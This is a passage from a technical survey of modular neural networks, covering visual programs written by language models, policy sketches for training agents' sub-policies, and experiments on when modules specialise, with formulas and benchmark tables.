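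That happens whenever the controller is undecided. Suppose there is one map on the stack and the controller gives Find a weight of 0.6 and Transform 0.4. Find would add a second map, while Transform would replace the first. After averaging, slot 1 contains 0.6 of the old map plus 0.4 of the transformed one, slot 2 contains 0.6 of Find's map, and p is (0.4, 0.6). No module produced these mixtures, and they are hard to interpret. The system therefore sharpens p with a softmax after each step. (A plain softmax makes numbers between 0 and 1 more alike, so anyone building this should multiply them by a large constant first.)

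Averaging lets the network learn without ground-truth plans because the derivative of the loss with respect to a module's weight in the average depends on that module's output. Each training question therefore provides information about all nine modules at every step, whereas REINFORCE provides information only about the plan it sampled. But the system has to run all nine modules every time.

These are the CLEVR results for the three trained predictors:

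| System | Ground-truth plans in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end module network (2017) | none | 69.0 |
| End-to-end module network (2017) | about 700,000 | 83.7 |
| Program generator and execution engine (2017) | none | training did not converge |
| Program generator and execution engine (2017) | 9,000 | 88.6 |
| Program generator and execution engine (2017) | 18,000 | 95.4 |
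| Program generator and execution engine (2017) | 700,000 | 96.9 |
| Stack network (2018) | none | 93.0 |
| Stack network (2018) | about 700,000 | 96.5 |

The 2017 end-to-end network used an older image network than the other two, which may account for part of its lower scores, so it is safer to compare each system's scores with and without plans. Without plans, the end-to-end network scored 14.7 points lower and the Stack network 3.5 points lower. On photographs, where a parser wrote the plans, they made little difference to the Stack network's accuracy on VQA, which was 66.0% with them and 65.5% without.

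After training without plans, the controller put over 98% of the weight on one module at a typical step, so a list of the top modules is a fair but inexact description of what ran. When Hu and colleagues forced the system to use only the top module at each step, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%, so the small remaining weights affected some answers.

A plan that the system found for itself also needs more checking than one it copied from an expert. For example, Find and Transform both receive the image and words from the question, but Transform also takes a map from the stack. The stack starts with a uniform map, so Transform could probably learn to find objects using that map, and without plan labels nothing in training would discourage this.

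By 2018, accuracy was no longer a reason to use modules on CLEVR. MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no named modules, scored 98.9% without any plans. Hu and colleagues argued for the Stack network because people found its steps easier to follow.

### Programs that call ready-made models

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which trains neither a plan predictor nor modules. The language model GPT-3 receives a few example questions with hand-written programs and writes a program for a new question. An interpreter runs the program line by line. The program can call 20 modules, some of them existing vision models and some ordinary functions for jobs such as cropping and counting. For GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 example programs.

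One of their examples answers "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?" Without the argument names, it is

```
BOX0    = Loc(IMAGE, 'mirror')
IMAGE0  = CropRight(IMAGE, BOX0)
ANSWER0 = Vqa(IMAGE0, 'What color is the curtain?')
RESULT  = ANSWER0
```

Loc, an object detector, draws a box around the mirror. CropRight keeps the part of the picture to the right of the box, and Vqa is a complete visual question answering network.

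These modules already had their roles before anyone put them in a program. The builder still has to check whether the plan is right and each tool is accurate, but no longer whether Loc specialised in locating things. In this example, Loc might box a window, or the crop might cut off a curtain that hangs partly behind the mirror. The plan is also coarser than those in earlier sections. A single line both finds the curtain and names its colour, and the program doesn't show how Vqa does this.

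*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) uses Codex, a code-writing model, to write ordinary Python. Codex is given each available function's purpose, inputs and outputs, but not its code. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, Codex wrote a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. With eight muffins and two children, the program returned 4. Python does the division exactly, whereas earlier module networks had to learn even their counting and comparing modules from examples.

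Surís and colleagues write that this approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true in the sense that the program computes the answer from the intermediate values it displays, but it doesn't guarantee module-wise faithfulness, which requires those values to be right. If the detector found only seven muffins, the program would still run as written, dividing 7 by 2, rounding down and answering 3.

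Programs can also hide a tool's failure. In one of ViperGPT's video programs, if the detector finds no dog, the code uses the whole frame instead. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but only someone who inspects the intermediate values would know that the detector had failed.

At first, having a language model write programs gave better results than using the underlying models alone. On a subset of GQA, VisProg scored 50.5% by voting over five runs, against 47.8% for its question-answering network alone, although a single run with randomly chosen examples scored only 48.2%. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, against 44.7% for BLIP-2, the model it uses for simple questions about an image.

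### Wrong plans and inaccurate tools

Every line of such a program produces a value, so a person can look for the first one that is wrong. Gupta and Kembhavi did this for about 100 examples per task. On GQA, wrong programs were the largest source of error and affected 16% of examples. On NLVR, where the system judges statements about pairs of images, the question-answering tool was the bigger problem, and they estimated that a better one could add up to 24 points.

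Language models have since become much better at writing code. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write VisProg programs and inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets. Very few of the programs were wrong, and most of the errors came from the vision models.

Marsili and Gkixoari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, provide a more direct way to compare the two kinds of error, because they improved the program writer and the object detector separately. The programs came from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. These are the scores on four of their benchmarks:

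| Benchmark | Original writer and detector | Better writer | Better writer and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench (sizes and distances in 3D) | 37.5 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| GQA | 57.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 68.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| RoboSpatial (spatial relations) | 60.5 | 61.8 | 69.5 |

Better programs helped most with 3D questions, where the original writer would, for instance, use an object's width when the question called for its height. On the other three benchmarks, nearly all of the improvement came from the detector. (The 3D result rests on only 100 test questions.)

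Wrong programs may still be more common than Wan and colleagues' count suggests. Marsili and Gkioxari also gave the same tools to several other language models. On GQA, programs by Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 65.2% and programs by GPT-4o 58.0%, a gap that must come from the programs. One possible explanation is that a program can be logically correct and still use a tool for something the tool does badly. Someone inspecting the failure would blame the tool, but a different program might have avoided the problem.

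The two groups also chose opposite ways to fix the errors. Marsili and Gkioxari trained on individual steps, without using any answers. For the program writer, they checked automatically that each program had the right format and ran without errors, and used Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge four other things, such as whether the plan covered every spatial relation in the question. For the detector, they used another model to filter its proposed boxes and trained on those that remained. This method depends on a good judge. Gemini agreed with human ratings of 100 outputs in 87% of cases, while two smaller open models agreed in 15% and 7%.

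Wan and colleagues trained the tools on final answers only, which brings back end-task supervision. Normally a program keeps only the detector's best box, and that choice blocks the gradient. They kept all the candidate boxes and calculated the probability of each answer as

P(answer) = Σₖ P(box k) · P(answer | box k)

They treated logical operations similarly. If p and q are the probabilities that the laptop and the chair are plastic, the probability that at least one of them is plastic is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The final answer then has a gradient with respect to the weights of every tool. In one example, the laptop was plastic, and training raised the predicted probability of this from 0.30 to 0.99.

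With BLIP as the question-answering tool, this raised accuracy on GQA from 51.0% to 54.7%. When Wan and colleagues corrupted half of the training programs by swapping modules or their inputs, accuracy still reached 53.6%. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also means most of the gain didn't depend on correct plans, so the gain is weak evidence that the tools got better at their own sub-tasks. The tools started with well-defined roles, and on GQA the training changed only the last four layers of BLIP's image encoder and answer decoder, which should limit how far the tools drift from those roles.

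### Programs compared with general multimodal models

General vision-language models have improved so much that splitting a question about a photograph into steps can now lower accuracy. Wan and colleagues found that a small model, InternVL1.5-2B, scored 63.2% on GQA when it answered the questions directly and 56.3% when VisProg programs called it for the individual steps. After training on GQA, the scores were 64.6% and 58.0%. The programs did no better with a newer detector and a newer version of the model, scoring 56.2% before training. They did transfer slightly better, scoring 44.7% on questions from Open Images, which neither version had trained on, compared with 42.7% for the directly trained model.

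Programs help more on questions about three-dimensional space. Marsili and Gkioxari show GPT-5-Thinking comparing the heights of a coffee table and a sofa by their size in pixels, which ignores how far away each one is. Their program looks up the depth of each object and corrects for it. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) likewise reports that general models struggle with varied 3D questions, even after special training on spatial tasks. Newer models have come out since these tests, so the gap may have narrowed.

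Much of the recent work on visual programs is therefore about 3D. *Task-Adaptive Grounded 3D-Programmers Using 2D VLMs* (2026) traces its approach through ViperGPT and VisProg to neural module networks, and uses it to create and edit 3D objects and scenes as well as to answer questions about them. In *pySpatial* (2026), a language model writes Python programs that operate on a sequence of images, and researchers can read and edit each program.

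*Reasmory* (2026) adds a compiler that checks each program before it runs, rejecting disallowed operations and steps with missing inputs. A program can pass these checks and still answer the wrong question. A general model then uses the program's results to give the final answer. Like the LSTM in the 2015 system, this model can affect the answer in ways the program doesn't describe.

On ordinary photographs, a program still makes mistakes easier to trace. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) had to train small extra networks, called probes, to estimate why general models go wrong. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model had encoded the visual evidence it needed but failed to use it. With the curtain program, one can look at BOX0 and see whether it contains the mirror. However, the program does not help trace errors inside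 the tools it calls. Marsili and Gkioxari's programs call GPT-5-mini for questions about an object's attributes, and an error inside that model is as hard to trace as in any other general model.

If a new system for answering questions about images needs readable steps, the natural first choice is now a program written by a language model. If it doesn't, a general model is simpler. Training modules from scratch makes more sense when no ready-made tool exists for the sub-tasks. In that case, a few thousand ground-truth plans are worth collecting if people can write them. If they can't, the Stack network's averaging is the best supported alternative here, but the system's builder will have to find out after training what each module learned to do.

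## Training an agent's sub-policies from policy sketches

When a question-answering network gets an answer wrong, backpropagation can trace the error through every module that ran. But an agent's actions affect a world outside the network, and gradients can't pass through it, so Andreas and colleagues trained the agent's modules with reinforcement learning. They circulated the method in 2016 with two test environments and published it in 2017 with a third.

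Their main test is a crafting game, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent walks around a grid, picks up raw materials and takes them to crafting stations. Two of its tasks are

```
make planks:  get wood, use toolshed
make sticks:  get wood, use workbench
```

Each list is a policy sketch. The agent gets a reward only for the finished planks or sticks, and the sketch doesn't specify what wood looks like or when "get wood" ends. Most earlier methods for learning sub-policies needed people to supply such details, for example as intermediate rewards or signals that a sub-task was complete.

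### Running a sketch

Each name b has one sub-policy, π_b, a small neural network with 128 hidden units. At every step, it receives a description of the current state s and gives a probability to each ordinary action, such as moving up or using the object in front, and to one extra action, STOP. The agent samples an action from these probabilities. Ordinary actions change the state, and the same sub-policy stays in control until the agent samples STOP, which passes control to the next sub-policy in the sketch without changing the state.

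A sub-policy doesn't receive the name of the task, so in a given state get-wood produces the same action probabilities whether the agent is making planks or sticks. A sub-policy can also start in any state, whereas an option in the standard options framework can start only in a specified set of states. Use-toolshed can therefore take over even when the agent has no wood.

*Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* points out that a sketch is fixed for each task, while a question-answering system assembles a new network for each question. For example, the sketch for making planks stays the same wherever the trees and the toolshed are.

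### The objective and the shared gradient

Write R_τ(s) for the reward that task τ gives in state s. Training tries to maximise the expected discounted reward, added up over all tasks:

J = Σ_τ E[R_τ(s₀) + γR_τ(s₁) + γ²R_τ(s₂) + …]

Andreas and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

Let qᵢ be the return from step i, meaning the discounted reward that the agent collected from then on. For the weights θ_b of one sub-policy, the gradient estimate is

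∇J = Σ_τ Σᵢ ∇log π_b(aᵢ|sᵢ) · (qᵢ − c_τ(sᵢ))

The outer sum covers the tasks whose sketches contain b, and the inner sum covers the steps at which π_b chose the action. Eight of the ten crafting tasks use "get wood", so its sub-policy learns from eight reward functions. STOP counts as an action, so the same formula trains a sub-policy both to act and to hand over control at the right moment.

### Why each task needs its own critic

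The term c_τ(s) is the *critic*, an estimate of the return to expect from state s in task τ. Subtracting the critic means that an action gains probability when the result was better than expected and loses probability when it was worse. This doesn't change the gradient on average, because the critic's value doesn't depend on the action and the average of ∇log π(a|s) over all actions is Σₐ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0. A good critic makes the gradient estimate much less noisy.

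A sub-policy's expected return depends on the task it is used in, so a critic can't estimate it with a single number. Suppose the agent is standing next to a tree with get-wood in control, and it already uses the toolshed (needed for planks) well but the workbench (needed for sticks) badly. The expected return might be 0.4 in "make planks" and 0.1 in "make sticks". A critic attached to get-wood would have to output one estimate for both, say 0.25. An average planks run would then come out 0.15 better than expected and an average sticks run 0.15 worse, regardless of what get-wood did. These errors cancel over many runs, but in any one batch they can outweigh the useful signal.

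Andreas and colleagues trained one critic per task, each a linear function of the state, by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and the actual returns. In a talk on the method, they reported an average reward of 0.40 with one baseline per sub-policy and 0.89 with one per task. The published ablation also showed a benefit from task-specific estimates. Replacing the critic with a single constant gave less than half the performance of the full version after three million episodes. Making the estimate depend on either the task or the state helped, and using both worked best.

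### One update for "get wood"

Suppose the agent is in the same state next to the tree and get-wood has only three actions: pick up the wood, move away, or STOP. The numbers in this example are made up.

In a planks run, the agent picks up the wood and finishes the planks a few steps later, for a return of 0.6. The critic predicted 0.4, so the difference is +0.2. In a sticks run, the agent chooses STOP without any wood and fails the task, for a return of 0. The critic predicted 0.1, so the difference is −0.1.

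The network applies softmax to one score per action to get its probabilities. For a difference A, the gradient is A(1 − π) for the chosen action's score and −Aπ for each other action's score, where π is that action's probability.

| | Pick up wood | Move away | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gradient from "make planks" | +0.14 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Gradient from "make sticks" | +0.03 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
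| Sum | +0.17 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Probability after | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The last row applies the sum directly to the scores with a step size of 1. Real training changes the network's weights instead, in much smaller steps. Neither task gives a reward for wood, but both make get-wood more likely to pick it up and less likely to stop without it. The two tasks have opposite effects on the score for moving away, which the sticks run raised only because something else had failed.

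### The training loop and the curriculum

Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample a task and run its sketch with the current sub-policies. Record the state, the action, the active sub-policy and the return at every step.
2. Continue with more tasks until the batch reaches its set size, which was 2,000.
3. Update each sub-policy using the steps it controlled, whichever task they came from.
4. Update each task's critic using the steps from that task.
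5. Collect a new batch, because the old one describes sub-policies that have since changed.

At the start of training, the agent learns almost nothing from long tasks because it rarely completes them. If each sub-policy did its job by luck one time in ten, the agent would complete a task with two sub-tasks once in 100 attempts and a task with five once in 100,000. Andreas and colleagues therefore began with the shortest sketches and allowed longer ones only after the average reward on every current task reached 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

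Within the current length limit, Andreas and colleagues sampled each task in proportion to 1 minus its average reward. If "make planks" has an average reward of 0.9 and "make sticks" has 0.4, the agent practises sticks six times as often. Both the length limit and this weighting sped up learning. They warn that an agent that spends too long on easy tasks may learn sub-policies that no longer generalise.

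### Three environments

The crafting game has ten tasks, each with a sketch of two to five names. In the hardest, "get gem", the agent has to make an axe first.

In the maze, the agent must reach a particular room, and sketches list directions, such as "right, down". Some doors are locked, so the sub-policy for "right" may have to find a key before going right. The agent's four sensors, one on each side, report the distance to keys, open doors and closed doors.

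The cliff environment has a simulated four-legged robot that must follow a winding path without falling off. Its sketches also consist of directions, but the actions control individual joints, so the robot has to learn to walk before it can go north. The rewards are less sparse here, because the robot gets a small reward for progress along the path as well as a large one for reaching the end. It loses reward for falling.

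### Results against four baselines

Andreas describes four alternatives in the thesis version:

- *Independent* learns a separate policy for each task and doesn't use the sketches.
- *Joint* learns one policy for all tasks and receives the whole sketch as an input.
- *Option–critic* learns its own sub-policies without names or sketches.
- *Q automaton* follows the older hierarchical abstract machines and learns a single network that estimates the value of each action in each sub-task.

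The modular agent reached a higher average reward than the baselines in all three environments. The thesis gives exact completion rates for the crafting game, without the Q automaton:

| Method | All tasks in training | Held-out tasks, sketch given | Held-out tasks, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.44 | – | 0.01 |
| Option–critic | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| Modular | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

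The comparison with the joint policy is the most informative because both methods had the same sketches. Compared with independent policies that never received the sketch, feeding it into one large policy raised completion by only 5 points, while using it to decide which weights run raised completion by 45 points. The joint policy also overfit to its training sketches and failed almost completely on new ones.

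For the last column, the agent had to find a suitable sequence itself. It kept its trained sub-policies and learned a new high-level policy that chose among them instead of among ordinary actions. The crafting game has eight names, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences of length four, a far smaller search than one over individual moves. Option–critic's 0.42 is respectable for a method that never had a sketch, but its sub-policies were evidently less reusable.

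### What the held-out tasks show about roles

In the thesis, Andreas takes the success on new sketches as a sign that the sub-policies have "in fact discovered the behavior suggested by the semantics of the sketch". This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect and comes from only two held-out tasks, each with four sub-tasks. To make a bed, the agent takes wood to the toolshed and then grass to the workbench. To make an axe, it takes wood to the workbench and then iron to the toolshed.

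The axe is a weak test of recombination because its sketch is identical to the first four steps of "get gem", which stayed in the training set, so the agent had already practised the whole sequence. The bed is a better test, since no training task goes from the toolshed to collecting grass, or takes grass to the workbench. The results combine the two tasks, so if the agent had made the axe every time, an average of 0.77 would mean a success rate of 0.54 for the bed.

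Training on reward alone also lets the sub-policies divide the work in other ways. Suppose get-wood always chose STOP immediately, and use-toolshed and use-workbench each fetched wood whenever the agent was carrying nothing. "Make planks" and "make sticks" would still succeed, as long as the state description includes what the agent carries. Adding "make rope" (get grass, use toolshed) wouldn't rule this out, because an agent that arrived with grass could go straight to the toolshed.

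Training seems unlikely to produce that arrangement, because several sub-policies would each have to learn to fetch wood, while get-wood gets practice from eight tasks. But a high completion rate doesn't rule it out, and the main text doesn't measure how well any sub-policy does the task it is named for. This would be easy to measure for get-wood by starting it on new maps and counting how often the agent has wood when it chooses STOP.

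Some names describe only part of what a sub-policy must do. The sketch for "get gold" is "get iron, get wood, use factory, use bridge". The task succeeds only when the agent has the gold, so the "use bridge" sub-policy has to both cross the bridge and pick up the gold. No other task uses that sub-policy, so it isn't trained to cross bridges for any other purpose.

### Learning the same sub-policies from demonstrations

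Trial and error is slow, and often someone can show the agent what to do. *TACO* (Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) combined sketches with recorded demonstrations. A demonstration of "make planks" might contain ten actions, while its sketch has two names. The demonstration doesn't show at which of the nine points between actions the agent switches from getting wood to using the toolshed. *PICO* (2020) notes that researchers call this setting *weakly supervised*, meaning that the order of the sub-tasks is known but the method has to infer the switching points.

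One could first guess the switching points and then train each sub-policy to imitate its own segment. TACO does both at once. It considers every possible alignment and weights it by how well the current sub-policies explain the actions. Let α_t(l) be the probability of the first t actions with the l-th sub-policy in control at step t. Then

α_t(l) = π_l(a_t|s_t) · [α_{t−1}(l−1) · π_{l−1}(STOP|s_t) + α_{t−1}(l) · (1 − π_l(STOP|s_t))]

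The first term in the bracket covers a switch from the previous sub-policy, and the second covers staying with the current one. At the end of the demonstration, α for the last sub-task is the likelihood of the whole sketch and all the actions. Backpropagation can maximise this likelihood directly, without a reward or critic. Training can settle on one alignment too early, so Shiarlis and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training to counter this.

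In the crafting game, TACO labelled 95.6% of demonstration steps with the correct sub-task. Guessing the switching points first gave 41.4% or 57.1%, depending on the network. Labelling accuracy is closer to a test of roles than task completion is, because it compares the steps assigned to each sub-policy with the correct ones. But the actions are the demonstrator's, so it doesn't show whether get-wood can get wood by itself. Shiarlis and colleagues also counted the sub-tasks completed by a simulated robot arm that dials numbers on a keypad, and the arm completed most of them.

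In the simplest environment, an agent visits coloured points in a given order. A method that guessed the switching points before training the sub-policies labelled 89% of the steps correctly, but the resulting sub-policies performed poorly. The states just before and just after a switch look alike but require different actions, so even a few wrong labels gave a sub-policy contradictory examples to imitate.

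*Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (2021) also removed the need for a sketch. Its network imitates demonstrations using a stack of memories that update at different rates, and a change in the higher memories signals the end of a sub-task. On the crafting game, it labelled 93% of the steps correctly without a sketch and 97% with one, compared with 90% for TACO in the same test. When the agent could observe only its surroundings, accuracy fell to 84% without a sketch and 72% with one. The paper attributes the lower score with a sketch to the crude way the sketch was fed into the network.

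The user still has to supply the number of sub-tasks. Without a sketch, the method also produces unnamed segments, so a person has to look at each one and decide its role.

### Predicting the sketch from instructions

In *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following*, Corona, Fried and colleagues (2020) connected the tiny artificial vocabulary of policy sketches to the sentences people use to give instructions. They used ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks with written instructions. A small network splits the instructions into segments and labels each with one of eight types, such as GOTO, PICKUP or CLEAN. On validation data, it got the whole sequence of types right 96% of the time. Each type has its own module, which acts until it outputs STOP.

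The training data for these modules mark where each sub-task begins and ends and which type it is, so each module's role was set in advance and it learned from expert actions for its own sub-task. Unlike get-wood, each module also receives the instructions and passes its internal memory to the next module.

Corona and colleagues ran the kind of test that the crafting experiments lack. They followed a recorded expert run up to the start of a sub-task, handed control to the agent, and checked whether it completed that sub-task. In rooms not included in training, the modular agent scored 57% on average, compared with 46% for a single network of the same design.

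The average covers large differences between modules. The modular agent scored 67% at cleaning objects, against 28% for the single network, and 73% against 42% at switching things on or off. It scored only 14% at walking to the right place, against 23% for the single network. The two agents completed about the same share of sub-tasks when carrying out whole tasks in new rooms, 7.0% and 7.1%. Poor navigation probably explains why the better modules made no difference there, since an agent has to reach an object before it can do anything with it.

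### Sketches written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly had a language model write the sketch, often with details that Andreas and colleagues deliberately left out. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate a *reward machine*, a diagram whose states are sub-tasks and whose arrows mark progress from one to the next. GPT-4o also wrote a sentence describing each sub-task and Python code that detects when the agent has completed it. For "make planks", the code would check whether the agent has wood, give a small reward if so, and move on to "use toolshed".

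In this method, the sub-policy no longer decides when to stop, and the agent gets rewards for completing sub-tasks in addition to the environment's own reward for the whole task. The agent solved three long puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles. Every baseline failed on these puzzles, including a language model that chose the actions itself. The agent also learned to mine a diamond in a 3D Minecraft-like world.

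The role now depends on the code being correct. If the check for wood mistakenly passed when the agent was facing a tree, training would reward facing trees. Creus Castanver and colleagues let a person review the output but don't require it. In their test on 1,000 tasks, larger open-weight models wrote correct plans and code more often than smaller ones, though another language model judged correctness. Some models were better at writing the plan than the code.

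The language model's contribution varies a good deal between systems:

- In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the model names each robot sub-task with a verb and a noun, such as "Grasp object", so that similar sub-tasks get similar names.
- In *STO-RL* (2026), it assigns every state of a small maze to exactly one sub-task in an ordered list.
- In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), it proposes several lists. The method trains an agent on each and keeps the list that earns the highest average return.

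Choosing sketches by the agent's return favours those that are easy to learn from, which may not be the ones whose names best describe what the agent does.

Many of these systems also do without separate sub-policies. Andreas noted in 2018 that sub-policies could share weights, with a vector for each name to distinguish them. ARM-FM trains one policy that receives a vector computed from the sub-task's description, so "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" start out with similar inputs. When Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, it needed both the descriptions and the sub-task rewards to keep performing well, because the learning signal was too weak without the rewards and the policy had no information about which sub-task was active without the descriptions.

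They also trained an agent on two tasks and then gave it a third made of familiar sub-tasks, which it solved without further training. This is only one demonstration, and it has the same limits as the bed and axe examples. Sharing all the weights also makes roles harder to check, because there is no separate get-wood module to take out and examine. One can only give the policy the words "get wood" and watch what it does.

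Robotics has moved in a similar direction. In *τ₀-VLA* (2026), a high-level policy writes the next sub-task in words and a single low-level policy carries it out. *Gamma* (2026) gives an idea of how much correct sub-tasks can help. On a set of memory tasks, a robot policy succeeded 84.1% of the time when a planner with privileged information supplied the right sub-task at every moment, and 17.9% when trained without sub-tasks. The planner also supplied the position of the relevant object and the exact time to switch sub-tasks, which a policy sketch would not.

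Deciding when to switch sub-tasks remains difficult. *Gamma* explains that a robot skips unfinished work if it switches too early and stalls if it switches too late. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent explicitly choose, before each turn, whether to KEEP its current sub-task or SWITCH and write a new one. This choice serves the same purpose as STOP, except that the next sub-task isn't fixed in advance.

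Training can also merge several steps of a plan into one sub-policy. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model breaks a task into sub-tasks, and a small network learns to carry them out. When a sequence succeeds, the small network also learns to do the whole task directly. An agent trained this way on "make planks" might at first get wood and use the toolshed as two named steps, and later do both as one. This reduces calls to the language model, but the plan no longer shows where getting wood ends.

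## Conditions under which modules divide the work

A plan specifies which modules run and in what order, but not which part of the work each one does. Even with a correct sketch, get-wood could stop immediately and leave use-toolshed to fetch the wood. Several groups have studied when modules do divide the work, using systems small enough to solve on paper or to train thousands of times.

### A network simple enough to solve

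In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that must reach one of eight objects. The objects differ in size, shape and colour, with two values for each, and every object has its own position. The input identifies the target by its features, using three numbers that are each +1 or −1, and again by its position, using eight numbers with only one switched on. The output also has two parts: left or right turns that depend only on the features, and a memorised routine for each object.

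A network can learn which way to turn from an object's features ("turn left for large objects") or from its position ("turn left for object 5"). Both rules fit the training data, but only the one based on features helps with an object that wasn't in that data. The same ambiguity arises in a module network when attend[truck] can mark either the truck or the road that trucks nearly always stand on.

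The paper defines systematicity using *rank*, the number of independent patterns in the data. A linear network needs at least that many different examples to learn the mapping. The full dataset has rank 8, so the network must train on all eight objects. The part that links features to turns has rank 3. Three objects chosen at random are enough to learn it 57% of the time, four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough. A network is systematic if it finds this lower-rank part and learns it separately from the rest. A network that generalises because its data contain only features doesn't count as systematic, since it had nothing to separate.

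The theory covers a linear network with one hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x. Its mapping splits into *modes*, each linking a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. Starting from small random weights, the strength π of a mode changes during training as

π(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) · e^(−2λt/τ))

Here π₀ is the starting strength, λ measures how strongly the two patterns occur together, δ measures how much the input pattern varies, and τ depends on the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while, then climbs quickly and levels off at λ/δ. It climbs earlier for modes with a larger λ.

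Write N for the number of objects, a for the strength of the position inputs (the number of copies of the position code times the square of its value), and b for the same quantity in the routine outputs. The modes that produce the turns have

λ₁ = √((N + a)(N + b)) / N

With eight objects and a = b = 1, this is 9/8. The modes for whatever is peculiar to single objects have λ₃ = √(ab)/N, or 1/8, so the network learns the general pattern much sooner. However, the general pattern has the positions mixed into it. If m is the number of turn outputs, the sizes of the two links to the turns are

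features → turns: N√m · π₁(t) / √((N + a)(N + b))

positions → turns: √(Nam) · π₁(t) / √((N + a)(N + b))

Both are multiples of π₁, so their ratio stays at √(a/N) as they grow during training. In the finished network, the positions supply a/(N + a) of each turn, which is one ninth in this example. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network keeps this unwanted link for every dataset in their family.

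The proof shows only that the link is never exactly zero. With ten features instead of three, the positions' share after training on every object would be 1/1,025, which would hardly matter. The link matters more when there are few examples and the position signal is strong. In a simulation with a = 4, the network trained on three of the eight objects did badly on the other five, even on the turns alone.

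Splitting the network into two modules helps only if each module has the right inputs and outputs. If one module produces the turns and the other the routines, but both receive the full input, the ratio for the turns module is still √(a/N). The equations also give the same final share as before, so this split changes how fast the network learns the turns but not how much they depend on position. According to the main text, the split removes the link from features to routines, but the equations in the appendix show that this link remains too. The unwanted links disappear only when one module connects features to turns and the other connects positions to routines. If the turns module also has to produce even one set of routines, the two mappings share a mode again.

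Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and, separately, the whole number they formed, with a different label for each number from 0 to 999. When all the outputs shared the same layers, learning the whole numbers made the digit outputs generalise much worse. With two separate branches, the digit error fell to nearly zero on new images. The whole-number branch did poorly, and its error on the training images never fell below about 40% of its starting value.

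Both branches received the whole image, so the experiment tested only a division by output. This division worked better than the linear theory suggests, probably because a nonlinear network can learn different features in each branch.

The theory implies that, for a module named attend[red], redness should be the only feature of the inputs that consistently predicts what training rewards. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a training set where many red things are Ferraris. The module may learn to find the Ferrari logo or typical car features, and then fail when a question asks for a red ball. Training on red balls, red doors and blue cars would break the link between redness and cars.

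### Two networks and two digits

The two modules in Béna and Goodman's experiment each receive one handwritten digit and can exchange information. If both digits are odd or both are even, the answer is the first digit, and otherwise it is the second. The modules also learned the reverse rule, so that neither digit would be the answer more often. In an ideal division, each module recognises its own digit and passes on to the other only whether that digit is odd or even.

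They measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: freeze the trained system, then train an extra network to identify each digit from one module's activity.
- *Ablation*: train one readout to identify the digits from both modules, then switch off a module and measure the loss of accuracy on each digit.
- *Correlation*: keep one digit the same, vary the other, and measure how similar the module's activity remains.

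Each method gives a number M for every pair of module and digit. They rescale it as (M − b)/(1 − b), where b is the value expected if there were no relationship. For probing, b is 0.1, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. A module's score F is its rescaled value for digit 0 minus its value for digit 1 (the numbers label the two images), and the score for the whole network is

|F⁰ − F¹| / 2

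which is 1 when each module is tied to a different digit and 0 when there is no division. As a made-up example, suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.50, so the module scores 0.44. If the other module is its mirror image, the network scores 0.44 as well.

A module can do its job well and still score low here. This module recognises its own digit well but loses points because it also contains information about the other digit. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. The three measures gave similar results, however, so the findings are less likely to depend on the choice of measure.

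All three rose sharply only when very few connections remained between the modules. Q, the measure of structural modularity, changes little as connections become this scarce, from 0.41 with about 62 of the 625 possible connections in each direction to 0.49 with about 6. A designer would do better to count the connections, or the numbers that modules can pass to each other, than to rely on Q.

Specialisation also depended on whether the environment had separate features for modules to specialise in. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, specialisation fell, because knowing one digit then reveals much about the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets. Photographs also contain many correlated features. For example, horses tend to appear on green backgrounds and cars on grey ones.

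Limited resources encouraged modules to specialise, but the resource that mattered most depended on which digits each module received. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules divided the work once each was too small to recognise two digits. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also encouraged specialisation. Giving each module its own output and using the more confident one as the answer reduced specialisation. One module often came to dominate the decisions, so it had to recognise both digits.

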